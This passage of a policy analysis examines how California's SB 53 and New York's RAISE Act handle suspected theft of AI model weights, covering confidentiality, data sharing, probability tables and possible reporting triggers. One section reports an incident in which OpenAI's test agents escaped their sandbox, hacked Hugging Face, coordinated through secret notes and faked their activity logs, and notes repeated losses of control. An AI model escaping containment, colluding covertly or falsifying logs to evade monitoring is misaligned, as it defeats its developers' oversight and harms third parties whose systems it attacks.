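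When the inquiry closes on Day 60, "we cannot tell" becomes misleading because it suggests that someone is still investigating. "We have stopped looking and do not expect to find out" would be accurate, though a company may be reluctant to write it.

### Who can read a report

Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through a portal to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

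Both states exempt reports of critical safety incidents from their public-records laws. The exemption lets officials refuse a journalist's request for a report, but it doesn't require the developer to keep quiet. It also doesn't usually stop a court from ordering a report's release in a lawsuit.

The Office and California's Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". When they do, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's DIGIT may send reports to "other governmental entities" and "may consider" the same risks, but does not have to. The New York exemption still applies after the transfer.

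Federal rules could change who gets a report first. New York and Illinois also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule, the option described under SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). If the federal government adopted a suitable reporting rule and a developer opted into it, New York's statute would still require the developer to send the state a copy at the same time. California's statute has no such requirement, so the Office of Emergency Services might learn of an incident only if a federal agency passed the report on.

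Hackers also target the offices that collect reports of security failures. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have had access to their information. A detailed report about a system that stores model weights would be worth stealing too, particularly if the developer hadn't yet fixed the weakness it described.

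In the EU, the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act cover information that authorities obtain under Article 55. These rules require the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, and public and national security. Anyone living in the EU can request Commission documents under a 2001 regulation on public access. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This exception does not apply if disclosure would harm public security.

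These rules protect the contents of a report better than the fact that one exists. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident. California officials don't have to disclose whether a report was filed. But if the Commission always confirms when there is no report, reporters will take its next "no comment" as a sign that there is one.

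### Sharing reports between states

A report in one state's files doesn't help officials in another. In September 2026, the online publication Lawfare ran Narayan's proposal to share reports through a platform for financial regulators. Narayan starts with the models that companies use internally, which are often more advanced than the public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards, so serious risks may appear before the public knows that a model exists. Unreleased weights are also the ones a well-informed thief would most want.

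Narayan argues that New York needs no new legislation to do this, and the statute supports him. The phrase "other governmental entities" easily includes other states, and DIGIT may share summaries of internal risk assessments as well as incident reports. DIGIT is also part of the Department of Financial Services, so a channel built for financial regulators would suit it.

California could receive such reports more easily than it could share its own with other states. Its list of permitted recipients doesn't clearly include them, because "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California agencies. Sharing might therefore go mostly one way unless California's legislature widened the list or the federal government relayed reports between states.

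Keeping reports confidential is harder. New York's law can exempt a report from the state's own public-records law but not from Texas's. California's exemption covers reports submitted to its Office of Emergency Services under SB 53, so it may not cover a copy sent by New York. A secure platform protects reports against hackers but not against a valid records request. A cautious DIGIT official wouldn't send anything sensitive until the states had agreements or exemptions of their own.

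Sharing would be most valuable when different people hold different parts of the evidence. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) includes this among its conditions for escalating before harm occurs. In the poisoning example, police in one state could have a suspect's saved conversations while a developer in another has a suspicious gap in its logs. But under the current laws, the developer doesn't have to report the gap until it has reason to connect the gap with an injury, so the new channel would carry the report only after someone had already made the connection.

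### Annual reports about a handful of companies

From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 doesn't exempt the report from public-records requests, so outsiders should be able to obtain it. California's Attorney General must produce a separate anonymized report about disclosures from covered employees, which might be the only report to reflect an employee's worry about an unreported theft.

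DIGIT's annual reports begin a year later, on January 1, 2028. They may also include recommended changes to the law and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT could use the last category to describe, in general terms, suspected thefts it had heard about, even if none counted as critical safety incidents.

Anonymity usually depends on there being many possible sources. Bot Mutiny notes that neither New York's law nor the state's announcement names any covered company, but anyone who follows the industry could list most of them. Suppose there are eight covered developers (an invented number), and an annual report mentions one incident involving model weights. Without further information, each developer has a one in eight chance of being the source. If six tell reporters that it wasn't them, the other two each have a one in two chance. Companies that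 had no such incident have good reason to say so, so the anonymity could disappear within a day.

The injury condition makes identification even easier, because an injury may well lead to a police investigation or a newspaper story. A reader could match the story to the entry in the annual report without contacting any company. They could use a listed developer's securities filing from the same year in the same way.

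Statistical agencies withhold small numbers. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, doesn't publish counts of patients between 1 and 10. If the state offices applied that rule to frontier developers, they would probably have to withhold every number except zero. They could instead combine several years or several kinds of incident, but a reader would learn nothing about weights from an entry such as "three incidents of all kinds since 2026." Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open problem whether repeated occurrences of the same failure are one incident or many, and with totals this small, that choice could double the figure.

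A reported count of zero thefts isn't reliable either. Both offices must leave out information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. A theft by a foreign government could fall under all of these. If an office omits such an incident without saying so, readers can't tell a year with no thefts from a year with one very serious theft.

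*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests a stricter standard. Its criteria for judging reporting systems include whether they explicitly cover near misses and whether officials have published records of how they received or handled specific incidents. California and New York have an official channel, a legal duty to report and rules for sharing. But their only provision on near misses is the clause about deceptive models, and anonymized totals don't meet the criterion for published records because they don't show how officials handled specific incidents.

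### What silence shows

Suppose someone at the Office of Emergency Services wants to know whether a developer's model weights were stolen last year, and the developer has filed no report. How reassuring that is depends on how often a theft leads to a report and how often reports are filed when no theft has occurred.

All the numbers below are invented. If the chance of a theft in a given year is 5%, then 10,000 such years would include 500 with a theft and 9,500 without one. The table compares two rules. Under a rule that requires injury, as the state laws do, developers report 1% of thefts and never report when there was none. Under a rule triggered by suspicion, they report 45% of thefts, but they also report in 5% of the years without a theft, because some suspicions are wrong.

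| Rule | What the official sees | Thefts | No theft | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury required | No report | 495 | 9,500 | 4.95% |
| Injury required | Report | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Suspicion enough | No report | 275 | 9,025 | 3.0% |
| Suspicion enough | Report | 225 | 475 | 32% |

The last column is the number of thefts in each row divided by the row's total. With no report under the injury rule, that is 495 out of 9,995, or 4.95%. The official's initial estimate was 5%, so a year without a report barely changes it. A report would show that a theft had occurred, but the official would receive one in only 5 of the 10,000 years.

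Under the suspicion rule, if a developer files no report, the chance that a theft occurred falls from 5% to about 3%, which is modestly reassuring. A report raises the chance to about 32%, so roughly two out of three reports would concern something other than a theft. Those reports would not be mistakes, since the developer did suspect a theft, and a 32% chance is more than enough to justify a phone call.

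The difference between the two rules is larger across the whole industry. If eight developers each have an independent 5% risk of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 33.7%. If none of them files a report, that chance falls to 33.4% under the injury rule and about 21% under the suspicion rule.

The suspicion rule's results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the suspicion rule | Chance of theft after silence | Chance of theft after a report |
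|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 32% |
| Developers report 9% of thefts, not 45% | 4.8% | 9% |
| Reports in 0.5% of years without a theft, not 5% | 2.8% | 83% |
| Reports in 20% of years without a theft | 3.5% | 11% |
| Starting chance of 1%, not 5% | 0.6% | 8% |

The share of thefts that developers report is the share they notice multiplied by the share of those they report. If they notice signs of half of all thefts and report 90% of what they notice, they report 45% of thefts. If they notice only a tenth, they report 9%, and the absence of a report is nearly worthless as evidence that no theft occurred, even though they comply with the law just as well. A legislature can change how much companies report, but a reporting duty by itself does little when a company never noticed the intruder. Detection is far from complete even for ordinary faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative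 AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Theft should be harder to detect than ordinary faults because thieves try to hide it.

The rate of unnecessary reports greatly affects how likely it is that a theft occurred when a company files a report, but hardly affects how likely it is when the company files none. Cutting that rate from 5% to 0.5% raises the chance of theft after a report from 32% to 83%. Requiring reports only after confirmed access to the weight store, rather than after every strange login, would probably lower the rate.

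The calculation also considers only whether a report was filed, but an official who can read the report learns much more. An account like the one drafted above, with confirmed access and nine missing days of logs, should raise the estimate well above that for an average report, while a note about an engineer's new laptop should lower it. This is the practical reason to include a statement of confidence on the form.

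Members of the public know less than the official, because they can't tell whether a developer has filed a report. A year with no news of a theft could mean that no theft occurred, that one occurred but nobody had to report it, or that a report is in a confidential file. The public might hear about a serious event another way, as they did with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which, according to Pho, SB 53 did not cover. Silence from a listed company is a little more informative, at least if the company is small enough that losing its weights would plainly matter to investors.

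The assumption that developers are equally likely to report every theft is especially doubtful. Suppose that criminals commit half of the 500 thefts and developers report 80% of those, while foreign intelligence services commit the other half and developers report only 10%. Developers still report 45% of thefts overall, and a year without a report still lowers the overall chance of theft to 3%. But intelligence services commit 225 of the 275 unreported thefts, so the chance that an intelligence service has the weights falls only from 2.5% to 2.4%.

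## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the dispute over a lower threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The California office that receives incident reports said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Although the confirmed intrusion was not known to involve theft of model weights, it is relevant to suspected theft because it started a dispute over whether developers should have to report security failures that haven't injured anyone.

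### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents got onto the internet from an isolated environment, reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in. Nobody had told them to attack another company. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret notes, and 700 joined the attack.

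Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' role the following week. Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 automated actions by the intruder, but it was still unclear whether the intruder had taken any customer or partner data. The developer in the test case is in a similar position on Day 3, when it has confirmed access but can't tell what the intruder copied.

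### Why the attack fell below SB 53's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company.

Neither statement, as quoted, explains which part of the definition the attack failed to meet. Three of the four kinds of incident clearly don't fit. The weights and loss-of-control clauses require death or bodily injury, and nobody reported any. The catastrophe clause requires far more harm than the attack caused.

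It is harder to say whether the deception clause applies, because that clause doesn't require harm. An outside investigation by the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. The law's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED nonetheless writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

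OpenAI could still argue that agents looking for test answers did not show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the clause also requires. A regulator could reply that an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the behaviors in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The investigators published their findings in late August, after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs when he testified.

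OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly anyway. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but neither KQED nor Mission Local mentions a formal report to the Office of Emergency Services.

OpenAI limited the scope of the disclosure. It allowed the outside investigators to examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A legal duty to report could have required OpenAI to cover those subjects.

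If a confirmed attack on another company was below the threshold, a suspected weight theft with no known victim outside the developer is further below it. A theft would also be easier to keep quiet. Hugging Face could announce the July attack because the agents had broken into its own systems. When someone copies a developer's weights, the developer is the victim, and other companies may have no evidence to publish.

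### Senator Wiener and OpenAI on changing the law

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, though he didn't consider the work finished. By September, he and others were telling Mission Local that abandoning his broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had been a mistake. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," he said.

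Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had reason to emphasize his foresight, but his reading is plausible. SB 1047 did not require anyone to have been hurt, and it applies even more clearly to a suspected weight theft because it explicitly listed theft of weights. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, also called the veto a mistake and compared the issue to national security, where "you don't wait for an attack" before deciding how to respond.

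Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which it said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local they didn't regret doing so. Khanna said regulation should be federal.

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047 too. On August 21, 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Constantin notes that it was the first major AI lab to do so. It made three proposals:

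- extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation
- require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents
- strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot get around a developer's internal controls

OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring an injury, and the word "could" might extend it to failed attempts. Constantin describes a duty to monitor for such incidents, which would presumably come with a duty to report them.

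A developer that loses its own weights is not a third party, however, so the definition would not cover the test case. The definition would apply if OpenAI's agents broke into Anthropic's systems and copied Anthropic's weights. Even then, on the natural reading, OpenAI would have to report its model's conduct, but Anthropic would have no new duty to report the theft. The proposal addresses the kind of incident OpenAI had just had. The security requirements might make weight theft less likely, but they wouldn't alert the state to a suspected theft.

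### The Carnegie report and the lack of an amending bill

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, its report on implementing SB 53. The title refers to an approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check what the companies say.

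The Carnegie report recommends that California ensure the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents". It also treats triage, meaning how officials decide which reports need attention first, as a design choice to make at the start. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to triage the incident reports.

The recommendation leaves open whether a suspected theft is a serious incident, but the reasoning behind it favors a fairly low threshold. Carnegie describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. A rule that requires a report only after someone is hurt produces almost no evidence about thefts in which nobody has yet used the stolen weights.

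Triage makes a low threshold easier to manage, because an office that can set aside a weak report in ten minutes can handle more of them. Officials could rank suspected thefts by how dangerous the model is, whether the developer has confirmed access, and how much of the traffic record is missing. The test case would rank high on Day 3 if the model had dangerous abilities, and the agency's message on Day 20 would move it higher.

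Mission Local's September 9 account of the responses mentions no bill to amend SB 53. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills in 2026, which left little time for one, and the next session opens on December 7. A comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

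### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but the suit does not appear to rely on SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its Civil Code section on public nuisances. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a forum post about the suit, lists the alleged violations under the same two headings.

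In the complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of, among other things, misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 has similar rules, which ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk and require large developers to follow their published frameworks. Bonta nevertheless chose older laws, which apply to any business and don't depend on whether an event was a critical safety incident. A developer that hid a suspected weight theft could face a similar suit if it had told customers that its weights were secure, but the state would first have to learn of the theft.

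In this case, the state learned a great deal when Bonta's office opened an investigation and issued a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced the subpoena around the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered mostly with public information and redacted messages.

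OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has identified. The company also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

### The case for reporting a suspicion

Supporters of a lower threshold want governments to hear about a danger while they can still act on it. The proposal for "pre-harm triggers" by Gomez, Harré and colleagues, described in the first section, rests on this argument. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticizes the current law on similar grounds, because a lab that discovers a new risk need not report its specifics until harm has occurred, so any earlier warning has to come from employees.

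An early report of a possible theft can't bring the weights back, but it could give a government time to act before an attack. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the government could look for the copy, watch for purchases of dangerous materials, or ask its intelligence agencies what they had heard.

A warning could also help other developers. Someone who steals an engineer's credentials at one lab may well try the same thing at another, and a lab that hasn't noticed the intruder needs to check its records before it deletes them. If that lab keeps login records for 30 days, a warning on Day 6 of the test case lets it search back to 24 days before the first alert. If the warning comes on Day 60, its oldest record is from Day 30, and it has already deleted the records from around the original intrusion.

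The Hugging Face case supports the idea that an outsider can alert a developer to an incident it has missed. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's disclosure may also have encouraged other developers to disclose incidents. In July, KQED cautioned that the lack of similar announcements from Meta and others didn't mean nothing had happened to them. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. The announcement may have led them to check their records, or they may have already known and found it easier to speak once a competitor had.

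Lowering SB 53's threshold wouldn't by itself get a warning to other developers, because AI companies are not among the bodies the Office of Emergency Services may share reports with. An amendment would also have to let the office pass on useful facts, such as the intruder's IP address, without naming the company that supplied them. Otherwise, Anthropic would hear about an intruder at Google only if a federal agency relayed the warning.

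*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A duty to report suspected theft would give officials a starting point for questions, but they would have no systematic way to verify compliance with that duty either, so a company that broke it might never be caught.

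### False alarms and investigators' time

Most objections to a suspicion trigger were raised in debates over other reporting rules, but they apply here too. The Office of Emergency Services was worried about the volume of reports when it referred to "every cybersecurity incident." The California Chamber of Commerce had already complained about vague triggers and too little time to investigate.

The events of 2026 make the worry about the volume of reports more serious than it looked when the only question was how often spies break into AI labs. If SB 53 had covered every loss of control during testing, OpenAI alone would have owed the state more than 80 reports. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit by four nonprofit groups, alleges that frontier companies have been investigating thousands of autonomous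 cyberattacks and similar events. A small office could not properly investigate thousands of reports.

Requiring companies to report only confirmed access to the weight store would avoid most of these reports. It would exclude an unusual login that turns out to come from a new laptop, and the agent that, according to the private suit, got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. It would still cover an agent that reached the weights from inside the company. That could happen more often than break-ins by people, since the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at the company. But officials should know if an AI lab's agents repeatedly reach its weights, even if that means several reports from the same lab.

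Confirmed access is a better reporting trigger than confirmed copying because investigators can usually establish access. Requiring proof of copying would eliminate nearly all false alarms, but it would also exclude thefts that leave no usable record, and a capable spy agency is the most likely thief to leave none.

The Chamber's complaint about time has more force in the first few days, when the people who understand the intrusion are busy removing the intruder and working with lawyers on a report would take them away from that. CISA heard similar complaints about its proposed federal rule. The usual answer is to stage the reports, as the EU's NIS2 directive and Code of Practice for AI do. In a first notice, the company need only report that someone got into the weight store, when it found out, and whether it can rule out copying. It can send the analysis weeks later.

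Staged reporting works only if the follow-up report is mandatory. SB 53 currently makes amendments optional, so a developer could send the state a two-sentence notice and nothing more.

### Leaks that alert the thief

Opponents of the SEC's disclosure rule argued that announcing an attack could tip off the intruder. A report of suspected weight theft could do the same if it reached the news. If investigators were watching a server they suspected held the copy, the thief might then move the weights. An intelligence agency that had warned the developer could also lose its source.

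This is mainly an argument against telling the public, so supporters of early reports can respond by proposing a confidential first notice. In California, that notice could go through the existing confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public-records exemption covers only reports of critical safety incidents, but it would also cover reports of suspected theft if the legislature added suspected theft to the definition of a critical safety incident.

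Confidentiality doesn't remove the risk. Officials can talk to reporters, and hackers got into a CISA system in 2024. A first notice should therefore leave out how the intruder got in, where investigators are looking and which agency supplied the tip. The office doesn't need any of that to decide whether to call the developer.

The Hugging Face case gives little evidence either way on this objection. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI controlled the computers they ran on, so publicity couldn't help them escape with anything.

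### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

Potential plaintiffs can quote a company's report of a possible failure. Firms told the Department of Homeland Security in its 2023 study that they feared disclosure of their incident reports, and events in the months after the Hugging Face break-in may have strengthened that fear. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI. Within four months of its announcement, OpenAI faced both the state's lawsuit and the private one.

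OpenAI's disclosure does not by itself explain the lawsuits. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and investigators would probably have traced it to OpenAI eventually. The private suit also names Google, which had not announced a similar breakout when KQED covered the subject in July. The lawsuits challenge OpenAI's conduct and its earlier public statements, so staying silent might have led to another accusation. OpenAI has objected to being singled out, but it has not used this as an argument against reporting, and it is asking for a stronger law.

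Even so, unlike OpenAI in July, a developer that only suspects a theft could stay silent with a good chance that nobody would ever find out. Its lawyers could reasonably advise that reporting creates a legal risk now, while silence creates one only if a stolen copy turns up.

The legislature could change that advice by limiting how others may use the report, as Congress did in CIRCIA, the federal incident-reporting law whose rule is still pending. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a CIRCIA report, and courts can't admit the report as evidence. Regulators generally can't base an enforcement action on information they got only from the report. Plaintiffs can still demand the underlying evidence, such as the company's logs and emails.

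California could copy these rules for its own courts, but it couldn't bind a federal court hearing a shareholder suit. The protection should also cover only the report, so that prompt notice to the state doesn't excuse a developer that lost its weights because it ignored basic security. India's planned incident database removes the threat of penalties for reporting, which makes it easier for companies to come forward but does nothing about those that never report. It might be better to protect companies that report on time and fine those that conceal a confirmed intrusion.

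### Which rules would catch the test case

A legislature that accepted these replies would still have to choose an exact trigger for reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports mandated transparency as a starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep up with AI. That is a good reason to let companies write their own safety frameworks, but a reporting duty needs a precisely defined event, or each company will decide for itself what to report.

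The table applies seven possible triggers to the test case, using New York's 72-hour limit and California's 15-day limit. It assumes that the intruder is human and nobody is hurt.

| Trigger | Clock starts | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious login | Day 0 | Day 3 | Day 15 |
| Confirmed access to the weight store | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 18 |
| Confirmed access, and copying cannot be ruled out | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 18 |
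| Reasonable suspicion of copying | Day 3, or Day 20 at the latest | Day 6 or Day 23 | Day 18 or Day 35 |
| Confirmed copying | Never | No report | No report |
| Injury resulting from the theft | Never | No report | No report |
| OpenAI's definition of August 2026 | Never | No report | No report |

If developers had to report every suspicious login, the state would hear only three days sooner than if they reported confirmed access, and developers would have to file a report for every engineer who logs in from a new machine. The earlier notice doesn't seem to justify the extra reports, especially since the developer knows almost nothing on Day 0 that the state could act on.

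It is harder to say when a suspicion of copying begins. The missing logs might be grounds for suspicion on Day 3, but a developer reluctant to report could wait for the agency's message on Day 20. Under California's 15-day limit, the report might then arrive on Day 35. By that time, another lab that keeps records for 30 days would have lost those from the first days of the intrusion.

Requiring a report only when access is confirmed and copying cannot be ruled out would not change the dates here, but it would give developers a reason to keep better logs. A company whose complete traffic records showed no large transfer would not have to report, while one missing nine days of records would. The condition would also exclude the case of the employee who opened the wrong folder, as long as the company could show that nothing had been copied. Its weakness is that developers would judge their own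 evidence, so the law would have to require them to keep it for officials to check.

The simplest amendment would be to delete the injury condition from SB 53's weights clause, which would make the report due on Day 18. The same change to New York's law would make it due on Day 6. A 24-hour first notice like the one in NIS2 would make the first report due on Day 4, and later updates would cover the agency's suspicion and the inconclusive end of the inquiry.

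All the access triggers depend on when the developer confirms the access. If it had taken three weeks to check whose machine the engineer's credentials were on, confirmation would have come on Day 21 instead of Day 3. A reasonable-belief standard, as in New York and Illinois, would limit such delays.
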